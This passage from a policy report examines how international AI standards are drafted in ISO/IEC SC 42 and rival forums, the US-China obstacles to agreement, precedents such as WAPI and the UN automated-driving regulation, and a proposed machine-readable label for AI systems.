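The agreement also covers only goods. That includes an AI toy, but a chatbot that runs on a foreign server is probably a service, and the WTO's services agreement contains a weaker duty to take account of international standards. Enforcement has also weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the members it needs to hear appeals. A government that loses a case can now appeal and leave it unresolved, unless both sides have agreed on another way to settle the dispute.

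### How a project moves through SC 42

ISO and IEC designed their procedure to meet the six principles, which is one reason it is slow. A single set of rules has covered both organisations since 5 October 2026. The table shows the usual path for a full international standard.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time | Rule for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary work (optional) | A group explores an idea | At most 24 months | The idea becomes a proposal or lapses |
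| Proposal | National bodies vote on whether to start | 8 to 12 weeks | A majority approves, and at least five members name experts |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group write successive drafts | No separate limit | The experts are satisfied |
| Committee draft (optional) | National bodies comment | About 8 weeks or more per round | Consensus |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
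| Approval | National bodies vote on the final text | 8 weeks | Same as enquiry; a committee can skip this vote if the text needs no technical changes |
| Review | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws the standard | Traditionally every five years | Committee decision |

The majority needed to approve a proposal has changed over time. An ISO guide to voting describes a simple majority of participating members, whereas recent editions of the rules have required two thirds of those voting.

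The votes and one round of comments take 36 to 40 weeks, so drafting and answering comments take up most of a project. Projects must now reach approval within 36 months (ISO, 2026). A full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months, but headquarters automatically cancels projects that miss the limit. From May 2027, each published text will have a "stability date" by which its committee must decide what to do with it. This replaces the fixed cycle of reviews.

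The two conditions at the enquiry stage allow a minority to block a standard. Suppose 36 participating members and four other national bodies vote, and 11 of the participating members vote against. Approval among participating members is 25 out of 36, or 69%, which is enough. But 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5%, are negative, so the draft fails. Blocking a standard therefore takes about a dozen countries, and neither China nor the United States can do it alone.

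### The guidelines on generative AI risks

The best-known Chinese-led project in SC 42 is a set of guidelines on handling the risks of generative AI. The proposal form, SAC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), names an Alibaba employee as project leader. It argues that existing ISO and IEC texts cover AI risk in general but don't list the sources of risk in generative systems or assign responsibility for them. For instance, a company that builds an app on someone else's model can filter the answers but usually can't change what the model learned in training. The guidelines would set out who should deal with each risk and at what stage.

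The first risk on the form is that generative AI could give untrained people the knowledge to cause harm with malware or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. China's national safety standard has no item that names any of these. The form also mentions manipulation, data leaks, copyright and attacks through prompts, but has no separate item on political content. China has thus offered other countries a list of hazards that is much closer to the European list than its domestic list is.

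The project has moved more slowly than China planned.

| Step | Date in China's proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Form dated April 2024 | Vote opened on 30 October 2024 |
| Working draft | January 2025 | Project entered the drafting stage on 21 July 2025 |
| Committee draft | August 2025 | Comment round began on 8 May 2026 |
| Draft for the main vote | July 2026 | Not reached |
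| Publication | January 2027 | – |

The guidelines are at stage 30.20, the start of the committee-draft round, according to ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* and ISO's project page. They reached that stage almost nine months late. The German standards body DIN dates the start of the project to February 2025. If the new 36-month limit runs from then, the guidelines must reach approval by February 2028. They can't get the 12-month extension because China proposed them as a technical specification rather than a full standard.

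A technical specification skips the enquiry vote and needs approval from only two thirds of the participating members who vote. The last steps can be quick, as when SC 42 released the final draft of another specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), in May 2025 and sent it for publication that August.

Chinese officials describe the guidelines as the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The project has passed the formal proposal stage, but "proposal" is still a fair description. ISO prints a warning on working and committee drafts that they may not be referred to as international standards. Draft status also matters under Article 2.4, because a government could reasonably argue that a text still open to comments is not nearly complete.

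### The alternatives to SC 42

Other forums are faster, have more specialised members or carry more political weight. None combines these advantages with SC 42's standing in trade law.

| Forum | Who belongs | Speed | Expertise | Legal weight of its texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | 39 participating and 26 observing national bodies in August 2024 | Up to 36 months, plus a possible extension | Experts chosen by national bodies | Strong under WTO rules |
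| ITU | 194 states, with companies as sector members | Can approve a routine text about two months after drafting | Strong on networks | Strong under WTO rules |
| Industry consortia | Mostly companies | Months | Engineers who build the systems | Disputed; force comes from contracts and use |
| Evaluation network | Nine countries and the EU | About 20 months to its first guidance | Government testers | Weak, because membership is limited |
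| WAICO | 29 founding signatories | No record yet | No record yet | Depends on who may join and how it writes standards |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with other participants | Periodic meetings | A panel of 40 experts advises it | None; it produces summaries |
| World Digital Technology Academy | Companies and research bodies | No set timetable | Engineers from large AI companies | Disputed, as for consortia |

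ITU's open membership has a drawback. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* cites criticism that ITU's procedures are not rigorous enough and let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies left as a result. A text written without those companies could qualify as an international standard and still have little effect on the systems most people use. The drawback of SC 42 is that its parent bodies, ISO and IEC, sell their standards, so a small company or a poor country must pay to read rules that a consortium would publish free.

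The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is too new to judge as a standards body. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its aims are general, such as keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing on 16 July.

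Together, the two reports name ten founding members: China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. None of them belongs to the evaluation network. If the two organisations wrote rival test methods, a developer might have to run both.

WAICO may instead spread standards through training and aid. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. Officials who learn to test models with Chinese methods may well use those methods at home, even if WAICO never votes on a standard.

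The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership but no procedure for writing standards. Yao reports that it first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the early findings of the UN's scientific panel. The UN's plan for the session on compatible approaches to governance allowed countries and others to make remarks, and the results would feed into a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs. A meeting of this kind can show that many governments want the same standard, but they still need another body to write it.

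American and Chinese companies have drafted a standard together at the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation. It covers supply-chain security for large language models, including data leaks, tampering with models and suppliers that break the rules. Hale's *First international standard for LLMs to be developed by US-China tech coalition* lists Ant, Baidu and Tencent on the Chinese side and Google, Meta and Microsoft on the American side. The companies did not commit their governments to anything, although Hale presents the work as collaboration between China and the United States.

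The companies probably succeeded partly because tampering with a model before delivery harms customers in any country, and partly because the standard doesn't require the parties to agree on which answers a model may give.

### Three coalitions, two years on

In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compared three overlapping groups of countries. The table gives the paper's ratings, in which responsiveness means how fast a group could write and revise standards.

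| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Standards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Tests, measurements, safety thresholds and management processes |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary and interfaces |

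The brief rates SC 42 low on expertise because national standards bodies are generalists. It recommends that the government institutes that test models advise those bodies, and suggests that the like-minded group could pass its finished standards to SC 42. The proposal for the United States and China depends on diplomatic support, and the brief describes American suspicion of Chinese influence as the main obstacle.

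Since then, the like-minded group has come closest to meeting the expectations in the brief. The evaluation network has nearly the same members, but it includes Kenya and does not have Germany and Italy as separate members. It has agreed on steps for automated tests but not on a safety threshold, and the United States did not join two of its joint exercises. The network issued its first guidance twenty months after its first meeting, which is faster than most ISO projects, but by less than would be expected from the "high" rating.

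The two governments have not produced the joint process standards the brief envisaged. The nearest results are the supply-chain standard, which companies wrote, and the guidelines on generative AI risks, which are mostly about process and went to SC 42. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat, so American staff administer the committee in which a Chinese engineer leads the project. The brief may have underestimated how useful the slow, inclusive forum could be to rivals, since neither side had to sign anything with the other or treat the work as a diplomatic concession.

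The prediction for SC 42 is half right. The committee is adding generative AI to its vocabulary standard, and the enquiry vote on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) closed in November 2025. A European listing gives March 2027 as the publication date, about 16 months after the vote closed. For interfaces, companies instead wrote the main agent protocols in consortia, and Chinese firms adopted one without waiting for countries to vote.

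SC 42 has also received proposal 26200, for a single standard covering the evaluation, ethics and interoperability of large language models. Voting closed on 9 December 2025. Only some parts of its scope are ready for agreement, so a dispute over ethics could hold up the test methods. The proposal also excludes proprietary models, which include the most capable ones.

### What China and the United States want

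China treats international standards as a national programme. Its market regulator announced on 24 November 2026 that China leads work on 29 general AI standards, covering subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 standards for sectors such as manufacturing and smart cities (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). Fifteen Chinese technical bodies share the work on the sector standards.

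Nearly 400 Chinese experts are registered in ISO and IEC's work on AI. 人民日报海外版 adds that 155 of the registrations are in SC 42, where China has experts in every working group and leads two of the groups, or 40%. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) counted 106 Chinese experts in SC 42 in July 2025. The two SC 42 figures may not be directly comparable, since the newer figure of 155 can count a person more than once.

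Sending more experts to meetings increases influence over drafts, because those who attend choose the definitions and answer the comments, but it does not add votes.

The United States relies more on companies. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. In February 2026 the centre said it would use the evaluation network to advocate for American interests and for rigorous measurement. Its stated aims include promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

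These positions leave room for a common text, since both governments accept voluntary standards and take part in SC 42. However, the origin of a draft matters, because an American delegation instructed to counter authoritarian influence may scrutinise a test method from China more closely than the same method from Singapore. China could reduce this problem by finding a co-sponsor from another region, as it has done in a smart-city project that includes experts from 16 countries.

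### Proposed, published and used abroad

The 78 standards that China leads are at very different stages, so the total is a poor measure of foreign use. In July 2026 China registered several preliminary projects, including one on controlling devices by eye movement. Standards on recognising human emotions have reached the final draft, and the first part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance is already published. According to the SESEC report, the working group that handles China's basic AI standards had led only six published international standards by mid-2025.

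Publication doesn't prove use either. Stronger evidence would be adoption by another country's standards body, a citation in a law or tender, or foreign laboratories testing products against the standard. China's best example is ISO/IEC 5259-4, the data-quality standard that a Chinese official says EU bodies have adopted as a reference for assessing compliance. Neither 付 nor 人民日报海外版 names those bodies or the document that cites the standard, so a reader can't tell whether it is mandatory for European companies, optional, or only listed in a bibliography.

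China plans to translate 78 of its national standards into 12 languages, including the series on large models and agent interconnection. It has published the first 15 translations, some of them in Khmer and Lao, and has begun joint standards projects with Cambodia and Laos. Those countries could adopt the texts directly, so the standards would be used abroad without a vote in Geneva. But a Chinese national standard that Laos adopts is still not an international standard in WTO terms, so neither China nor Laos could rely on it to challenge a third country's rule.

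China also has a working group with Russia studying how to test the abilities of large models. It holds talks on testing methods with the European committee for AI standards, and these could matter more for trade because of the committee's role under the AI Act.

### Drafting in one forum and voting in another

Countries can use both a fast forum and an open one. A small group can write a text, use it for a year or two and then submit it to ISO and IEC. The new rules replace two older routes for adopting finished documents with a single process, which is open to recognised outside organisations. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing a program's components, became ISO/IEC 5962 through one of the older routes in 2021.

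An agent identity record could follow the same path. Companies would first try out its five fields in a consortium, and SC 42 would then vote on the version that worked. The message formats around it change so often that a standard for them would be out of date before voting ended.

The members of the evaluation network could submit their test guidance too, through their national standards bodies. The guidance would gain standing in trade law and readers in many more countries. In return, China and every other participating member could comment and vote on it. Network members who find that unacceptable can keep the guidance within the network, but they can't then expect other countries' regulators to treat it as the international standard.

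## What blocks agreement and how to tell the causes apart

A committee can often find the real motive behind a technical objection by changing one feature of the proposal and seeing whether the opposition stops.

| Cause | Sign | What to change as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A government restricts its own companies too, or objects to who will see the information | Take out the sensitive detail |
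| Industrial advantage | The proposal contains terms that help certain companies but don't serve its stated purpose | Offer the same protection, with any company free to supply it |
| Pace | Drafts run late whoever proposed them, because the law or the technology is still changing | Move the settled parts forward separately |
| Unequal capacity | Members vote in favour but send no experts or comments | Pay for an expert and supply the texts free |
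| Agreement on paper only | Everyone adopts the text, but assessors reach different verdicts | Have both sides assess the same product |

These causes can overlap. A government with a real security worry may still choose the solution that suits its own companies, so it is worth testing for both.

### Security

World trade law leaves security largely to each government. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a country withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also lets countries restrict trade in certain circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States disagrees, and in 2022 it rejected rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. A trade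 complaint is therefore unlikely to make a government share its weapons-related test questions or drop a measure like the US bulk data rule.

Security rules can also disrupt the drafting of standards. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to export technology to it. Explaining an unpublished design to a Huawei engineer in a committee meeting can count as an export. Commerce took five years to fix the problem, with a rule issued in July 2024 (Federal Register, 2024).

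| Date | What Commerce allowed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Work with Huawei on 5G standards, under a temporary licence | Other standards; the licence ended in August 2020 |
| June 2020 | Release of low-level technology to Huawei in standards organisations | Other listed companies |
| September 2022 | The same for many other listed companies, if the standard was meant for publication | More than 400 entities listed since June 2020 under other provisions |
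| July 2024 | Qualifying standards work, now outside the export rules altogether | More advanced technology; standards that nobody intends to publish |

Meanwhile, American companies stopped sharing information in some international standards bodies, and those bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation told Commerce it expected its lawyers to forbid any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another warned that listed companies, once excluded, might not disclose security flaws they found. Commerce concluded that losing American influence over standards was a far greater threat than releasing low-level technology.

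These rules reduced American companies' influence, which suggests that security was a real motive. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the listing also hurt a competitor of American equipment makers.

The 2024 rule should protect most discussion of a public test method for AI. It would probably not protect a confidential annex of questions about biological weapons, because nobody intends to publish it. The best remedy is to settle before the first meeting what delegates may legally share, and to limit the common text to methods that each side would publish anyway.

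Even a narrow agreement requires each side to have some confidence that the other will keep to it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at China's main AI conference that July. Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Their main grievance was export controls. Several argued that a shortage of chips leaves laboratories with less computing power for safety tests, though they have an obvious interest in making that argument.

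One session at the conference proposed a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a common reporting format. The proposal was modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and conduct to avoid collisions while remaining adversaries. An incident format requires little secret information. According to news reports in July, China was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, so it may soon need its own exemption for standards work.

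### Industrial advantage

Wi-Fi's original encryption had serious flaws, and in May 2003 China published its own security standard for wireless networks, WAPI. In November it announced a ban on making, importing or selling wireless network equipment that didn't comply. The ban was due to start on 1 December, but China gave foreign companies until 1 June 2004.

Gao (2008) reports in *WAPI* that China's government treated the encryption algorithm as a national secret and released it to eleven Chinese companies, including Huawei and Lenovo. Cromer, in *China's WAPI Policy*, puts the number at two dozen. Foreign manufacturers had to obtain WAPI through a production agreement with one of these potential competitors, which could charge high fees or ask for valuable designs in return.

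China's decision to keep the list of partners is a sign that it was seeking industrial advantage. The need for better encryption doesn't explain the list, because the government could have licensed WAPI to every manufacturer on equal terms, as Cromer points out. IEEE, the engineers' association that was writing Wi-Fi's next security standard, 802.11i, had even offered to incorporate WAPI into it.

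Intel said it had no plans to make WAPI chips, and three US cabinet members wrote to China's vice-premiers in March 2004. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), an American industry presentation, quotes their objection that the rules would force foreign suppliers into joint ventures and technology transfer. By April only one Chinese company had certified WAPI products, and its access points were expensive and didn't work with existing Wi-Fi.

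The two governments settled on 21 April 2004. China suspended the requirement indefinitely, agreed to revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign companies, and promised to take part in international work on wireless encryption. The United States in effect made a side payment by promising to ease some high-tech export restrictions and to support China's bid for "market economy status" in the WTO.

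China then took WAPI to ISO and IEC. According to Gao, three of the five Chinese representatives missed a meeting in Florida that November because the United States refused them visas. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds and the Chinese delegation walked out. China Daily (2005) reported the delegation's complaint that "international monopoly forces" were blocking WAPI in favour of 802.11i. In March 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. *China's Wireless Encryption Standard Rejected* (2006), a trade-press article in Redmond Channel Partner, reported that WAPI won only 22% support. China tried again in 2009 and withdrew the proposal in 2011.

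WAPI survived in China in a weaker form. In December 2005, three Chinese agencies told government buyers to prioritise domestic wireless technology, which they could do because China had not joined the WTO's agreement on public procurement. From 2009, Chinese phones with Wi-Fi also had to support WAPI, though few people use it.

The case shows that a large market isn't enough to impose a standard when suppliers can refuse to serve it and domestic products can't replace theirs. But the Chinese complaint had some basis, because American companies already profited from Wi-Fi and the visa refusals helped their preferred standard. A committee should therefore look for industrial advantage in the established technology as well as in its competitor.

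The best remedy is for the standard to specify what the technology must do without restricting who can supply it. Any company should be able to license the required technology on equal terms, and the standard can leave room for national choices. A later draft of WAPI did this by letting users choose between a Chinese cipher and AES, the cipher most of the world uses. China's identity codes for agents would raise the same concern as WAPI if a foreign company could get one only through a Chinese competitor.

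### Pace

The standards for the EU's AI Act show that a project can fall behind even when its sponsors want it to succeed. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee started work while the rules were still changing. Its deadline was 30 April 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. According to *Lost in Vagueness*, by late 2025 the standards were expected in early 2026 and 25 pieces of work were still in progress.

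The committee also had to write much of the content itself, because international standards on managing risk mostly deal with risks to an organisation, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. Its instructions were also in tension. The Commission's research centre wanted a few general requirements that were still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses, while the formal request was for technical specifications that assessors could verify, with separate provisions for particular uses where relevant.

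In October 2025 the European standards bodies took emergency measures, assigning small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts and allowing a standard that passed its public enquiry to skip the final vote. Skipping the vote saves time but gives national bodies one less chance to object.

The EU then postponed some of the law's duties in 2026. The start date for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to study the standards before they have to meet the duties, but people affected by these systems must wait 12 to 16 months longer for protection.

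The Commission first proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were ready, with the later dates as the deadline, but the final law uses fixed dates. Fixed dates are harder on the drafters, but they stop opponents of a rule from postponing it by slowing the committee.

More time won't by itself make the standards precise. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness without setting a metric or a threshold. A technical report that Europe has adopted defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no laboratory can test. *Lost in Vagueness* recommends stating which result must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand.

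One medical system detects kidney cancer in tissue images, and researchers attacked it with images altered to fool it. Another looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and researchers trained it on Chinese patients and tested it on American ones. Both are image classifiers of the same general type, and both studies used the same measure of accuracy, but passing one test would be little evidence that a system could pass the other.

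The paper's remedy is a public repository of tests, which the standards bodies would update as companies propose new methods. That would help the standards keep pace, but a company could pick the easiest test. The standard should therefore specify who selects the test for each use.

To tell slow science from deliberate obstruction, a committee can put the vocabulary and the reporting format forward separately from the test methods. If those parts pass while the test methods wait, the delay is probably due to slow science. A member who objects to parts that everyone else considers settled may have another reason.

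### Unequal capacity

The first obstacle is access to the rules. *Lost in Vagueness* notes that copyright restricts access to the adopted report on robustness, so researchers often use other definitions. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case mostly about toy safety, that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the ruling does not make every ISO text free. One participant told the US Commerce Department that most traditional standards bodies earn a significant share of their revenue from sales, so governments that want free standards will have to replace that income.

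Staff cost more than documents. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), China's experts take part in 13 groups under SC 42: five working groups, six joint groups and two ad hoc groups. If a country wanted one expert in each, and each spent a day a week reading drafts, writing comments and attending meetings, it would need a travel budget and the equivalent of 2.6 full-time specialists, whom a small country may not have.

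In WAPI's second attempt, five national bodies, including Kenya's and the Czech Republic's, voted for the project and promised to take part. The Kenyan and Czech bodies then took no part in resolving the comments. They may have lacked money or interest, and an outsider can't tell which from their absence alone. The way to find out is to offer a funded place. If the country then sends an expert, cost was probably the obstacle.

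Developing countries have made building capacity a priority. Graylin and colleagues report that at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, most non-government groups ranked safety first in their submissions, while governments put more weight on building capacity. The UN secretary-general proposed a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing, and more than 20 states had nominated centres for a training network.

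Places on training courses can tie a country to the trainer's methods, so long-term funding that the country can spend on experts of its choice is a better remedy. Committees could also publish drafts free of charge during the comment period. They could test every method on the modest hardware that a small laboratory has, because otherwise a country can gain a vote on a test that it cannot run.

### Agreement on paper only

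Some disagreements appear only after a standard is adopted. Suppose two countries adopt the same sentence requiring an X-ray system to keep an "appropriate" level of accuracy in new hospitals. The system is right 92% of the time where its makers developed it and 88% elsewhere. The wording allows one regulator to tolerate a drop of five points and approve the system, and the other to tolerate only three and refuse it.

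In other cases, a country supports an international text but writes a different one for domestic use. China leads work on the SC 42 guidelines on generative AI risks, and in December 2025 its experts discussed a national standard on the same subject. The national standard's drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, had also worked on the international guidelines. SESEC reports that they planned to borrow the guidelines' framework but expected their technical specifications to be largely unsuitable for China. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard first.

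Standards bodies have names for these differences. An *identical* adoption keeps the whole text, and a *modified* one marks and explains each change. A standard that follows the text more loosely is *not equivalent* and doesn't count as an adoption. SESEC expects the national standard on generative AI to be not equivalent. China's 2025 standard on assessing AI risk management already is. It follows the process in ISO/IEC 23894 but adds its own risk levels and a way of calculating them.

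A country can write its own version of an international standard in good faith. Faveri and colleagues point out that a new rule can improve on an existing one, although it makes the overall set of rules more complicated. Problems arise when a government tells foreign companies that it "follows" the international standard and they discover the differences only at the test laboratory.

Governments can also use the same word for different aims. Graylin and colleagues found that people close to China's regulators use "safety" mainly to mean security and control of information. The Chinese and British governments could therefore both accept a joint statement on "AI safety" without committing themselves to the same test. Naming the hazard, such as help with a chemical attack, lets negotiators see the difference before they sign.

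The most reliable remedy is to include worked examples in the standard. If the standard includes rulings on ten borderline systems, with reasons, and laboratories in each country reach the same verdict on ten more, there is some real agreement on how to apply it. Each government should also publish a clause-by-clause list of its deviations from the standard, as a modified adoption already requires.

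### What automated driving had in its favour

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved a global technical regulation on automated driving systems. China, the EU, Japan and the United States had jointly proposed the framework for this work in 2019. The 1998 agreement that governs such regulations requires consensus among the parties that vote, so neither the United States nor China blocked the text.

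The regulation requires a manufacturer to show that it has a working system for managing safety and to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Track and road tests check the manufacturer's claims. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. The general standard for comparison is a competent and careful human driver.

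Countries didn't have to give up their own approval systems. European authorities approve a vehicle before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own, and both can use the same technical requirements. Each government still decides whether driverless cars may use its roads and who pays after a crash. A country that votes for the regulation must start its domestic adoption process, but it may decide not to adopt the regulation. The 1998 agreement doesn't oblige countries to accept foreign certificates either. A companion regulation under a 1958 agreement is meant to create that obligation, but the United States and China don't belong to that agreement.

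The security barrier also remains. A US rule of January 2025 bars new cars with Chinese driving software, starting with the 2027 models. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore meet every requirement in the agreed UN text for showing that a car drives safely and still be unable to sell the car in the United States.

Standards for large models lack several of the conditions that made agreement on automated driving possible. A driving system performs one task and can be judged against a "competent and careful" human driver, but no person does everything a chatbot does. Every government also counts a crash as harm, whereas an answer that one country calls harmful may be ordinary journalism in another. Crashes are visible and common enough to reveal a bad system, but a model's contribution to a biological attack might remain hidden until it was too late to prevent it.

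Another difference is that few governments have an authority for large models equivalent to the vehicle regulators, which could already order recalls and had negotiated with each other for decades. The main car-producing regions also sell to one another, so they all gain from common requirements.

Narrow uses of AI come closer to meeting these conditions. Software that reads X-rays has one task, can be judged against a radiologist, and falls under an existing medical regulator. An international safety case for such software would be a more realistic next step than one for every general-purpose model.

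Even the driving regulation has not yet been shown to work in practice. Its term "unreasonable risk" leaves nearly as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" robustness. Whether the agreement holds will depend on how regulators treat similar safety cases.

### A label that leaves the threshold to each country

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for countries to share evidence about AI systems without adopting the same limits. Each system would carry a machine-readable label, like the nutrition facts on food. The label would list the system's identity, developer, intended use and known limitations, along with information on bias, energy use and the origin of the data. National law would determine which values are acceptable.

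One example is a label file for a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. The file gives a ratio of 0.87 between the rates at which the system selects two groups, and includes a warning that nobody has validated the system for children. A country that requires a ratio of at least 0.80 could accept the system, while one that requires at least 0.90 could use the same file to refuse it. The file also lists the system's category under different countries' rules.

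The proposal deals well with two of the obstacles by making national differences explicit and by letting developers add modules for new risks while the core changes only every few years. It could also plausibly spread without a treaty, as lists of software components did after the US government began to require them from suppliers.

The bias field is weaker than it looks because developers choose which measures to report, provided they include at least one overall measure and one for subgroups. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job, and a system selects exactly those 80 people. It scores perfectly on "equalised odds" because it makes no mistakes in either group. But its selection ratio, the women's selection rate divided by the men's, is 0.60, well below the four-fifths mark. A developer could report equalised odds and leave out the selection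 ratio. Wasi and colleagues would require the developer to explain that choice, but a regulator couldn't calculate the ratio from the explanation.

A cryptographic signature on a label can prove that nobody changed a score after the developer signed it, but not that the score is accurate. The developer may also have picked an easy test set. The proposal therefore calls for independent auditors to repeat the tests on the same data. They would catch a false score, but they would also have to check whether the data represents real users. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation methods are still immature, and that without better ones the label could encourage "compliance theater".

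The label doesn't remove the other obstacles. Large companies can fill in forms and pay auditors more easily than small ones, although a single form would cost a small exporter less than four different ones. The proposal also suggests letting auditors query live systems, which a government may refuse if the auditor is foreign. Its three main measures don't cover whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, the hazards on which governments have most reason to cooperate.

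The proposal needs a trial before it goes to a standards committee. Hospitals in two or three countries could ask suppliers of the same kind of software for the label, with the bias measures fixed in advance. The hospitals could then count how many of their usual questions the label let them answer and how often independent test results contradicted it.
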